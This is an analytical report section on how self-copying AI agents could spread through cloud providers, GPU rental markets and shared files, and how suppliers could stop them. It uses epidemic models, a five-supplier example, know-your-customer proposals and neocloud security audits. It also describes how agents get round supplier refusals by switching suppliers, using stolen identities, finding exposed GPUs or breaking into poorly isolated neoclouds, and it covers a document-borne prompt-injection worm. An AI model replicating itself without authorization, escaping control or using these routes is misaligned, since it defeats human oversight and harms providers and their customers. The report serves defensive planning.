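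Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments could make self-sovereign agents rarer but couldn't rule them out, because copies can run with different providers in different countries. But by their own survival condition, a whole group of agents would die out if refusals and shutdowns kept new copies from starting as fast as existing ones disappeared, although someone could release another. Whether suppliers can achieve this depends on how easily an agent refused by one of them can get the same service elsewhere.

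## Whether supplier concentration corresponds to hubs

Large cloud providers and payment firms resemble hubs in that each is connected to many customers. But a hub matters in an epidemic because it catches the infection from some neighbours and passes it on to others, and a firm that rents out machines ordinarily does neither.

### What the nodes and edges would be

The terms of the epidemic models apply fairly well to an agent that breaks into machines but badly to one that rents them, because an ordinary purchase doesn't infect the seller or put its other customers at risk.

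| | Epidemic on a network | Agent that breaks into machines | Agent that rents machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Person or computer | Machine | Copy of the agent, or supplier |
| Edge | Contact | Route for taking over another machine | Purchase |
| What passes along it | Infection | Working copy | Money one way, use of a machine the other |
| Role of the largest nodes | Catch and spread the most infection | Same | Sell to the most customers |
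| If a defender removes one | Its edges disappear | Same | Customers may buy elsewhere |

The mathematics of directed networks, where an edge can carry infection in only one direction, makes the difference exact. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the SIR threshold for such networks as

T_c = E[k_in] / E[k_in k_out]

where k_in is the number of edges through which a node can catch the infection and k_out is the number through which it can pass it on. An infection reaches a node with a probability proportional to k_in and then has k_out ways to leave. A hub with 100 edges in each direction therefore adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the sum behind E[k_in k_out]. A firm that only sells machines has a k_in of zero, so it adds nothing, however many customers it has.

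Such a firm can still affect growth, because its decisions change how often attempts to start a copy succeed.

### A growth equation without a network

Crawley and Tanaka describe a population of agents without saying who is connected to whom. They count an agent only if it is running and can help to add more agents. A rented machine with no working agent on it doesn't count, and a controlling program counts as one agent together with its helpers. If the agents work independently, their number N changes according to

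τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

As before, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, τ is the average time an attempt takes, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt. An agent lasts 1/μ attempts on average, so the reproduction number is R = κq/μ.

A supplier can lower q by refusing suspicious customers, lower κ by limiting how many machines an account can rent, or raise μ by closing accounts that agents already use. Halving q halves R, and none of the three effects involves a square.

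### When larger groups succeed more often

Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns agents that pool their work. They treat an attempt as a search for a sequence of actions that works. Searching one step deeper resolves a fixed fraction of the remaining failures, but it also multiplies the number of sequences to try. The chance of failure therefore falls only slowly as the amount of work increases. If the amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents, the chance of success is

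p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate measured for a group of N_ref agents, and β describes how much they gain from collaborating. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to offset its losses. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink, although 500 of the same agents would multiply.

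The value of β is very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents writing programs to exploit known software flaws. The fits gave values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, that range would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three data points, and the task did not involve adding agents to a population.

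Poor coordination could also prevent growth. In one version of the example, a shared communication channel limits how much useful work the group can do. The critical size then rises to about 550, and no population can grow if β is below 0.026. In another version, members of large groups get in each other's way, and the population grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 members.

The model assumes that machines never become scarce and that the fraction of agents lost doesn't rise as the population grows. It also assumes that one joint success lets every member add κ agents, for a total of κN. This fits a discovery that all members can use, such as a flaw found in thousands of servers, but it fits renting less well because the agents have to pay for each machine. If a success instead provided a fixed number of machines, A, each attempt could add at most A agents while losses would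 keep rising with N, so the population could never grow beyond A/μ.

Where the model applies, even modest hardening by suppliers could help against a small population. If suppliers cut κ by a fifth in the example, the required success rate rises from 20% to 25% and the critical size rises from 463 to about 2,900. A population larger than the new critical size would keep growing.

### An example with five suppliers

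A simple illustration with invented numbers extends the growth equation to several suppliers. Suppose each agent makes b attempts to start a copy during its lifetime. It makes a share w_i of these attempts at supplier i, where each succeeds with probability a_i and adds one copy. Then

R = b × Σ w_i a_i

In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, b is 1/μ, κ is 1 and q is the sum.

Suppose b = 4, every attempt has a 50% chance of success, and five suppliers receive 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of attempts. R is then 2. If the largest supplier shuts out all agents and they do not try elsewhere, R falls to 1.2. If the two largest shut them out and they do not try elsewhere, R falls to 0.7 and the population shrinks.

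Each supplier contributes to R in proportion to its share of attempts, so the largest accounts for 40% of the total. If the suppliers were five hubs with degrees in the same proportions, the largest would account for 58% of their combined squared degree and the two largest for 81%. Concentration among suppliers therefore helps a defender less than concentration among hubs does in an epidemic, even before any agent changes supplier.

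If agents can switch freely, R depends only on the easiest supplier that remains open:

| Defence | R without switching | R with free switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest supplier closed to agents | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Two largest closed | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Four largest closed | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| All five open, each with a 24% chance of success | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When agents can switch suppliers freely, covering every supplier matters more than how concentrated the market is. The population stops growing only when every open supplier has a success rate below 1/b, or 25%. If four of the five suppliers close but the last one still accepts half of all attempts, growth continues. Cutting the success rate to 24% at all five stops growth whether or not agents switch.

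The 25% limit depends on how many attempts an agent can make. An agent that could try 40 times would have to fail more than 97.5% of the time. Automated programs can easily fill in application forms, so a supplier may achieve as much by limiting repeated attempts as by making each check stricter.

The effects of hardening also combine across different kinds of supplier. If cloud providers and payment firms each reduced the success rate of their own step by 30%, the combined rate would fall from 50% to 24.5%, just enough to bring R below 1. This works only if the agent cannot avoid either step, for example by using a stolen account.

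### Between no switching and free switching

In practice, some share s of blocked attempts would move to another supplier. With the two largest suppliers closed, R is 0.7 + 1.3s, so the population shrinks only if fewer than 23% of blocked attempts move.

Agents might learn by trial and error which suppliers to avoid. Suppose each agent starts with no such knowledge and wastes only one attempt on each closed supplier it tries. With the two largest suppliers closed, it would waste about 1.7 of its four attempts on average, and R would be 1.14. If it also told its copies which suppliers to avoid, R would rise towards 2 over the following generations.

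The population could adapt even if no agent ever switched suppliers. Suppose every copy uses the same supplier as its parent, and 100 agents are running when the two largest suppliers close. The 65 agents that depend on those suppliers leave no copies, but the other 35 leave two each. The next three generations have 70, 140 and 280 members. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows more generally that selection can raise a population's average rate of unauthorized copying while each agent's own rate stays fixed. The R of 0.7 in the table therefore depends on the assumption that each copy chooses its supplier independently of its parent.

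Limited capacity would restrain agents that do move. If the remaining suppliers could start only 100 copies a week and each copy lasted four weeks on average, the population could not exceed 400. But capacity limits do little against the first few copies, which need only a few GPUs.

Alternative suppliers may also charge more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines the yield of an AI instance (a fixed amount of computing power) as the number of new instances its resources can finance in one cycle. If an agent could pay for two copies at its usual supplier but the alternative charged twice as much, switching would reduce its yield from two to one. Higher prices could therefore stop growth without any supplier refusing service, although they would also affect ordinary customers who had to move.

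Each new account also gives a supplier another chance to detect the agent. Unlike a refusal, losing its machine after detection stops the agent from trying again. If suppliers shut copies down twice as fast, each copy would make two attempts instead of four, and R would be 1 even with free switching. Larger populations may also leave more traces, which would raise μ as N grows.

Getting R below 1 might not end the problem. At R = 0.7, one released agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, agents in total before its line dies out. Regular releases would sustain a population, and increasingly frequent releases could make it grow. Cadotte describes such growth when a growing population of authorized agents produces unauthorized copies faster than monitoring removes them.

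Cadotte also shows that two groups of agents can each decline alone but grow together. Suppose one group is good at earning money and the other at obtaining accounts. If each agent leaves 0.7 copies of its own kind and enables 0.4 copies of the other kind, their combined number grows by 10% per generation. Testing each kind separately would miss this growth.

### When a supplier can spread the infection

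A provider becomes a hub in the epidemic sense if agents break into the systems that control its customers' machines. They might get into the provider through one compromised customer, and would then have access to other customers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get administrator-level access to a hosting company's machines.

This resembles malaria, which passes between people and mosquitoes but not directly from person to person. For SIR infections on a network with two kinds of node, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give a threshold for the product of the two transmission probabilities:

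T_p T_c = (E[k]/E[k(k − 1)])_providers × (E[k]/E[k(k − 1)])_customers

T_p is the chance that a compromised provider infects a given customer, and T_c is the chance of infection in the other direction. Suppose every provider has 101 customers and every customer uses two providers. The threshold is then T_p × T_c = 1/100, which a 10% chance of transmission in each direction reaches. If every customer used only one provider, an outbreak could not spread from one provider to another.

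The number of customers again enters as a square, so a provider with ten times as many customers contributes about a hundred times as much to E[k(k − 1)]. *Multi-state epidemic processes on complex networks* analyses the malaria case using SIS-type equations and finds that the threshold disappears if the mean squared degree grows without limit on either side. A few enormous providers could therefore make spread easy even if all customers had similar numbers of accounts. But if the providers' size is limited, securing them alone can stop the spread. In the example, reducing T_p below 1% does so even if every compromised customer infects its providers.

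A provider that restored its own systems but left its customers' machines infected might also soon be reinfected by them. *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (2026) describes this feedback between hubs and their neighbors in the SIS model and finds that temporarily isolating whole nodes breaks it. In OpenAI's test environment, agents regained control of a package server with a key that earlier agents had left behind.

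A shared store of passwords and access keys can also be a hub. If 50 machines can read the store and its keys open 200 others, it contributes 50 × 200 = 10,000 to the sum used to calculate E[k_in k_out]. Splitting it into ten separate stores, each with five readers and 20 keys, reduces the total to 1,000. Every machine stays in the network, but a break-in at one store exposes only 20 keys instead of 200.

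Some suppliers can pass contamination to their customers but cannot catch it from them. Mizukami, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Outbreak of Gastrointestinal Infections Associated with Escherichia coli*, describe an outbreak in Toyama, Japan, in which 1,896 people at 25 schools and childcare facilities fell ill after a local company supplied milk it had not pasteurized properly. The children did not infect the dairy, so the number of cases was roughly proportional to the dairy's size. A defender can stop new exposures from such a source by closing it and recalling what it has already sold.

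Software marketplaces can also act as hubs. In tests for *AgentWorm*, 82% of attacks through a marketplace for agent add-ons succeeded, compared with 63% across all routes. If infected agents could also publish add-ons there, the marketplace would both receive and spread the infection, as a hub does.

### Files shared between agents

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* match the epidemic models most closely. Each simulated user had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact each other and were connected only through documents that users exchanged and asked them to read. An infected assistant remembered the attacker's instructions and wrote them into later documents, which could infect other assistants that read them. The nodes are therefore assistants, and an edge runs from one to another if the second reads the first's documents.

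The largest simulations had 30 assistants each, and every run began with three infected documents. Across 12 runs with four language models, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. A few assistants caused most of the infections. The top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run.

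Having many readers did not make an assistant more susceptible. Among assistants that had at least five turns to act, 93% of those with many readers became infected, compared with 92% of those with few. An assistant's position in the network affected how early it met the infection and how many others it could pass it to. Two of the three largest spreaders had also received an infected document at the start, so they had more time than most to infect others.

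A single file could contribute more to the spread than any assistant's memory. In one run, a document written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not remove such a file, so reading it could reinfect the assistant.

The benefit of targeting depends on the model as well as the network. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and the top fifth of infected assistants caused 49% of infections, compared with 65% to 80% for the other models. These estimates are rough because each model had only three large runs. In 36 smaller simulations, with at most 12 assistants each, measures such as the average number of contacts did not predict how far the infection spread.

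This attack also had a chokepoint, an outside service run by the attacker that restored the full instructions in each new document. In a version without it, infected assistants left the instructions out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step of a chain and about 65% at the next. Blocking access to the service would therefore weaken every chain, however many assistants the attack had reached.

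### Asking which supplier each copy used

A defender could adapt acquaintance immunization to self-copying agents by identifying which supplier each detected copy used. Defenders already know which suppliers are large but may not know which ones agents can use most easily.

The number of working copies started at supplier i is proportional to w_i a_i, the supplier's share of attempts times the fraction it accepts, as is its contribution to R. A small supplier can therefore matter more than a large one. For example, more copies start at a supplier that gets 5% of attempts and accepts nine in ten than at one that gets 40% and accepts one in ten. If a supplier accounts for 5% of detected copies, a defender would need to trace about 59 of them to have a 95% chance of finding that supplier at least once.

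Food poisoning investigators do much the same when they trace suspect meals to a common supplier. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* explains that they combine this tracing with data on who fell ill and laboratory tests of the microbes. Account records could help trace agents to a common supplier, as invoices do for food, and similarities in code could show which copies were related.

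Counting cases by supplier can mislead when nearly everyone uses the same one. In the Toyama outbreak, Mizukami and colleagues surveyed 302 pupils at two schools, of whom only 16 had not drunk the milk. Illness was 2.4 times as common among those who had, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 8.9, so the comparison was inconclusive. The link was much clearer across schools with different milk suppliers. On June 18, the odds of a pupil being absent or leaving early were about 22 times as high at schools supplied by the company as at other schools. Defenders would likewise need to compare a provider's share of detected copies of an agent with its share of ordinary customers.

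Detected copies are also a biased sample. A supplier that never checks its machines will report no copies, even if it hosts more than a supplier that monitors closely and reports many. Identifying such a supplier would require other evidence, such as payments or network traffic traced from known copies.

Repeating the count after a supplier closes would show how many agents have moved. Suppose a fixed number of running agents started 100 copies a week, 65 of them at the two largest suppliers. If those two closed and the other three went from 35 new copies a week to 50, then 15 of the 65 blocked attempts, or about 23%, would have moved. In the five-supplier example, that would leave R at almost exactly 1.

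## Hardening cloud providers and GPU rental markets

A self-copying agent can get machines from a cloud provider by renting them or by breaking in. The two routes call for largely different defenses, so a provider can guard against one carefully and neglect the other. It has to recognize customers it shouldn't serve to prevent rentals, and keep its software up to date and its customers isolated from one another to prevent break-ins.

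### The market for rented GPUs

The three largest cloud providers have recently lost a little market share. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), citing Synergy Research Group, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63% in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was 61%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. TelecomTV lists another twelve firms with about 1%.

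One percent of this market is worth about $1.7 billion a quarter. Renting one GPU at $2 an hour costs about $4,400 a quarter, so that revenue equals the rent for about 380,000 agent copies using one GPU each. A population of agents could therefore grow very large without using any of the three biggest clouds.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud sales and has become more so, while cloud sales have become less concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies use many of their chips themselves, and Meta keeps most of its chips for its own work, so their share of ownership is a poor guide to where a stranger can rent one or two GPUs.

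Neoclouds, the smaller firms that mainly rent out GPUs, are a more likely source. Synergy estimated that they had 5% of the whole cloud market in early 2026 and a substantially larger share of the AI part. Nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers by the second quarter, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Reuters' *Musk's grim outlook hits neoclouds as debt concerns mount* cites estimates of about 100 neoclouds from the research firm Gartner and more than 200 from Elon Musk. Gartner also thinks 80% of them could lose their independence by 2032. That would leave fewer firms to harden but not fewer GPUs, because other companies would probably buy the machines.

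Peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai are a tier below the neoclouds, and anyone from a hobbyist to a data center can rent out GPUs on them. The marketplace handles the payment, but the machine's owner may know nothing about the customer. On permissionless compute markets such as Akash Network, a customer describes the machine it needs, owners bid to supply it, and the customer pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. The market itself doesn't check identity, so a defender would have to persuade individual owners to refuse agents or make the cryptocurrency harder to get.

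Identity checks get weaker toward the bottom of the market, and cryptocurrency becomes easier to use. Large clouds usually require a payment card or a company they can invoice. Neoclouds that sign contracts worth billions know who their customers are, while those that rent single machines by the hour may ask for little more than a card. Some marketplaces sell credit for cryptocurrency. Permissionless markets are small, but a few hundred GPUs would be enough to run a few hundred copies of a small model.

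Privately owned GPUs are outside the rental market, but AI agents could still use any that their owners leave open. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes the security firm Intruder's scan of about two million internet addresses with one million exposed services. Many of the services had no password protection, because much of the software for running AI models doesn't turn it on by default. Some let anyone who found them use capable models for free. In government, finance and other sectors, Intruder also found more than 90 exposed systems for managing AI agents, and a stranger could have changed their instructions.

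An agent could use such a machine without renting anything, so no supplier could refuse it. Intruder sells scanning services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The scan also doesn't show how many of the machines had a GPU that could run a model good enough to copy itself. Turning on passwords by default would close many of the machines to outsiders with little trouble for anyone.

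### From opening an account to losing it

An agent that rents machines faces several controls, starting with an identity check. Banks must verify who their customers are, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of firms that sell computing power. Providers would also look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government.

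Egan and Heim write in a footnote that an AI model might behave like a computer worm, copying itself and trying to acquire more computing power, so providers should make sure that each customer is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop an agent that signed up under an invented name, but not one that used a stolen identity, paid a person to open the account, or worked through a company that a human had registered.

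An identity check can still slow growth by making each account more expensive. The agent that earned $200 a week needed more than five weeks to save the first week's rent for a second copy. If it also had to buy a verified identity for, say, $150, it would need almost eleven weeks. The added expense would barely delay an agent with a higher income.

Payment screening comes next. Even if each account has a different name, a provider may notice that ten of them use the same card or that the cardholder lives on another continent. Providers have much less to compare when customers pay in cryptocurrency, although payments from the same wallet can still connect accounts.

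The provider then decides how much the customer may rent. Large clouds commonly give a new account no GPUs until the customer asks for some, and may raise the limit as the customer builds a record of paid bills. A limit of one GPU wouldn't stop the smaller Qwen model, but it would rule out the larger one, which needs two.

Limits also make the identity check more effective. Without them, an agent that passes the check once can rent machines for a hundred copies, but if each new account can rent only one GPU, the agent needs a hundred identities. Providers could apply such limits without asking ordinary customers for extra documents, but a startup that suddenly needs fifty GPUs would have to wait or prove who it is.

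Once a machine is running, the provider can monitor how the customer uses it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider could learn without reading the customer's code or data. The provider knows which hardware the customer rents and for how long, and can measure network traffic and how hard the chips are working. From this it can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. It can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test.

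That is enough to spot a very large training run, but not to recognize a self-copying agent. A model planning how to rent its next machine puts about the same load on a GPU as one answering customers' questions. An agent that scans the internet for vulnerable machines is easier to notice because its outgoing traffic is unusual. One that earns money from freelance writing may leave no technical trace that distinguishes it from a legitimate business.

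The last control is suspension. Egan and Heim consider it a major advantage of cloud computing over selling chips, because a provider can cut off access at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export. Heim and colleagues include worm-like AI systems among the things a provider might switch off.

Providers need to respond quickly, because making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the self-replication experiments. If a provider needs a week to investigate a complaint, an agent with enough money could start many more copies before it loses the first machine. A quick temporary freeze, followed by a human review, would stop more copies but also interrupt service for more legitimate customers.

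### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues group these tasks into four roles for cloud providers. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper stores basic information about who used how much computing power. A verifier checks customers' identities and whether they are doing what they claim. An enforcer limits or ends access for customers who break the rules.

They compare this with the duties of airlines, which keep passenger lists, check identities and refuse to board some people. Financial firms do much the same to prevent money laundering. Compute providers already have some similar duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

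The roles depend on each other. A provider that keeps no records can suspend an account but can't find the others that the same customer opened. Investigators would also need these records to trace a detected copy to the accounts that paid for related copies. If intruders control the provider's own systems, they may be able to alter the records or undo a suspension, so the provider needs to secure those systems before it can enforce its rules reliably.

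The scheme covers firms that rent out hardware, not those that sell access to a ready-made model. An agent that rents a cheap server without a GPU and pays a model company for each request would fall outside it. The model company would then have to do the monitoring, which it is better placed to do because it can read the requests.

### Rules built for much larger customers

Both proposals were meant for companies that train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim would apply their checks only above a threshold of total computing, and would exclude the computing used to run models after training. Heim and colleagues focus on customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Running one copy of an agent may cost $1 to $8 an hour. At that rate, the $100 million that a leading model might cost to train would run about 1,400 to 11,400 copies for a year.

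This difference also affects methods for catching evasion. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers a developer who splits a training run into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold, much as criminals divide a large cash deposit into many small ones. The developer might run the pieces one after another, run them at the same time under different accounts, or disguise the training as another kind of work, such as a weather simulation.

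Their method has two steps. The first classifies each job by its total number of operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job counts as training if all three exceed their thresholds, and as possible training if only one or two do. The second step adds up each customer's jobs from these two groups that ran in sequence or exchanged a lot of data. If the total is above the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, an inspector takes a closer look.

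Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can't defeat the first step, because false activity only adds to the computing a job uses. They acknowledge that the method could fail if developers learn to train parts of a model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them. They argue for the method but haven't tested it on records of real cloud use.

The method relies on knowing who the customer is. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud providers already have to verify customers' identities, but Egan and Heim found no such requirement in the United States in 2023. Providers do collect names, billing addresses and card details, but they don't necessarily check that these are genuine. A developer with ten convincing identities would look like ten customers, so the second step would not add their jobs together.

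A single copy of an agent uses far too little compute to reach the thresholds. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first step. That is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A copy running on two H100s at full speed would need about 16 years to reach the lower threshold and about 1,600 years to reach the higher one.

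A large population would use that much computing together, since about 190 such copies running at full speed would perform 10^24 operations in a month. But each copy fits on one machine, so it needs no fast connection to others, and its own total is tiny. The first step would class all 190 as harmless and the second would skip them, even if they all belonged to one customer.

Lowering the threshold to one or two GPUs would bring agents into the scheme, but also students, small companies and people who rent a GPU for an afternoon. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold to spare such customers. A lighter rule, such as verifying identity before a first GPU rental and keeping limits low for new accounts, would work better against agents than a threshold on total operations.

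Seferis and Fist want providers to share information about large customers with each other or with a regulator, using coded identifiers instead of names. This part of their proposal would carry over well to spreading agents. If providers shared the identifiers of accounts they had suspended for running unauthorized agents, a smaller share of the copies blocked by one provider could succeed at another, but only among providers that take part and only until the agent gets a new identity.

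### Checking what an agent has acquired

Providers see an agent only from outside. The company running the agent can impose controls earlier, before a machine or password the agent has obtained becomes usable. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes such a system for agents that are allowed to buy things.

Ordinary spending controls can miss what an agent actually obtains. An agent might be approved to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The price, seller and delivery could all match the approval, yet the machine could come with an administrator's password and access to outside networks. Checks on the payment would find nothing wrong. Spending limits also don't restrict free services, so an agent allowed one helper could sign up under four names and get four.

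In their system, a program called a broker stands between the agent and the seller. It records the agent's purchase request, reserves the money and places the order. The broker quarantines whatever arrives so that the agent can't use it yet. It then queries the seller about what the new machine or account can do, and compares this with what the agent is allowed to have, counting everything it already holds. The broker releases the purchase only after this check, and the agent can use it only through the broker, without ever getting the real password. A refund doesn't free up room for another helper unless the first one is actually gone.

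Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 prepared sequences of events involving five kinds of purchase. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with software that starts isolated programs on a computer, it completed both harmless cases, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the rules work as designed but provide little evidence of how they would perform against an opponent who looks for cases the researchers didn't think of.

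The protection holds only if every purchase and every later use goes through the broker. An agent that already has its own wallet, or finds a password on the internet, can bypass it. Nobody who released a self-copying agent on purpose would install a broker either. The system could still reduce the number of agents that escape from legitimate companies, so fewer new agents would join a population that would die out without them.

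Some clouds offer a simpler version of the same idea. Amazon, for example, has separate permissions for starting a machine and for giving that machine a particular set of access rights, so a company can let its agent start machines without letting it assign those rights.

### The law on cloud customers

A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models. It would have exempted providers that ran an approved program to deter abuse. Heim and colleagues saw the proposal as a first step and wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers who use very large amounts of computing.

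The proposal's requirement to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its identity checks come from a January 2021 order on foreign hackers who use American servers. The proposed rule will not bind providers unless the department issues it in final form. Even then, it would do little about an agent with a stolen American identity, because it is meant to identify foreigners.

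Congress has concentrated on China. Egan and Heim describe a bill from July 2023 that would have banned support for remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. They opposed a blanket ban because they thought it would make American firms lose customers and push China to build its own clouds. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. Such a law would give providers a reason to find out where their customers are, but its sponsors were not worried about AI agents that rent a single A100.

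European rules deal mainly with security. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists the European Union's NIS2 Directive and Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 sets security duties for 18 critical sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will be enforced from 2027, will require manufacturers of digital products to build in protection and accept reports of flaws. A British bill has similar aims. These measures could make break-ins harder, but they don't require cloud providers to know who rents their machines.

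The Atlantic Council found that US efforts to find and fix flaws in cloud systems were fragmented and voluntary. In early 2025, the government dissolved its board for investigating major cyber incidents. The agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had also lost staff and lacked a confirmed director. Providers have commercial reasons to protect their customers, but no public body reliably checks whether they do.

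### Breaking into a neocloud

In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that agents might take over a neocloud. "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," he wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. He expected agents that escaped control to run more copies of themselves there. He called on neoclouds to greatly improve their security and on companies with strong security models to help them.

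A neocloud would be a much better target than the average company, because it has thousands of machines with suitable GPUs. An intruder who controlled its management systems wouldn't need an account, an identity or money.

A few weeks earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had published evidence that many neoclouds had poor security. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Acting as ordinary customers, they compared the software on each cluster with public lists of known unsafe versions and checked whether they could see or reach anything belonging to others. They looked only for publicly known flaws, some of them more than three years old.

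The researchers found several ways past the separation between customers. On some clusters they could see the names of other customers' machines, 532 of them in one case. One provider's monitoring page had a key that could read every customer's records, including those of banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. On several providers' machines, a program could escape the container meant to isolate it and take control of the surrounding virtual machine. The researchers didn't try to escape the virtual machine itself, which they cite as an example of how a second barrier can limit the damage.

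In the most serious case, the provider's customers shared the software that managed their machines. Much of that software was over two years out of date, and parts of the system were reachable from the public internet. The researchers built a working attack in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second account of their own. Another customer on this system sold access to AI models. An intruder could have read what that customer's users sent and perhaps altered the answers, which some users' agents would then have followed as instructions.

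These findings would matter to an agent in different ways. Running code on another customer's machines would let it start a copy of itself, and this is the kind of access that would make a provider a hub. Reading another customer's records wouldn't let it start a copy, though the records might contain something useful.

Agents could also spread through machines that providers don't clean properly between customers. Some providers passed machines on without setting them up from scratch. Nanos and colleagues also point out that certain components have their own processor and storage, so changes to them can survive when the provider wipes the server's disk. An infected machine might then go to a customer who had no contact with the previous customer.

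The sample consists of providers that let SemiAnalysis test their clusters, and the individual cases don't establish how common each flaw is. SemiAnalysis also publishes ratings of neoclouds, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the differences between them. But it reports how many providers it tested and when, and in every case it either confirmed the repair itself or got written confirmation within 90 days. Large clouds had flaws too. Microsoft's Azure passed some of the software checks but ran outdated GPU drivers in tested environments.

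Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said in November 2026 that only one neocloud he had looked at separated customers from each other well enough to consider, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*. He thought some leading neoclouds he had spoken to didn't understand the basics. Nebius had already announced that Databricks chose it after a rigorous evaluation.

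Nanos and colleagues are less certain that AI has changed the threat. They expected a surge in newly reported software flaws and found no clear change in most of the programs they use for testing, although reports had risen for Nvidia's and AMD's AI software. They say open models make it trivial to turn a public description of a flaw into an attack. But when they tried this, two of the open models often refused, a third sometimes produced attacks that didn't work, and the researchers wrote much of the code by hand or checked it with another model.

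Old flaws are a problem even if the threat doesn't change. Only a handful of the providers tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others updated their systems monthly or less often. Together AI was the only neocloud the researchers knew of that paid outsiders to report flaws.

Most providers fixed the problems the researchers reported. Some were slow, silent or confrontational until SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. After an earlier round of tests, one company's marketing staff asked twice to have a sentence about visible machines removed or reworded because it might harm the brand. The company's engineers had already fixed the fault.

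Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, responded to Sutskever's warning by offering to help. CoreWeave pointed to the access controls, encryption and network protection it already had, and Nebius had hired the security firm CrowdStrike. In October 2026 CoreWeave announced further measures that let customers hold their own encryption keys, approve each visit by its support staff, and verify the hardware before releasing any secrets to it.

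These measures mostly protect a customer's data from the provider and from anyone who has broken into the provider's systems. They would help against an intruder trying to steal a model, but less against one that is only trying to use GPUs, since idle machines contain no secrets. The more relevant defenses against unauthorized GPU use are separate management systems for each customer, full reinstallation between customers, and an alarm when machines that nobody has rented start running jobs.

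Good separation between customers can contain an intrusion that starts with one customer's mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a Modal customer's application as a base, which was possible because the customer had designed it to run any code sent to it. According to Modal's statement in ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*, the agents' code stayed inside that customer's container and reached no other customer, so the agents got some free computing but didn't turn Modal into a hub.

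### What the controls cost

Monitoring conflicts with customers' privacy. CoreWeave plans to offer hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a GPU processes it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it would also stop the provider from inspecting a machine it suspected of hosting an unauthorized agent. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest, but expect this to need more research. Until then, a provider would have to rely on the customer's identity, payments and network traffic.

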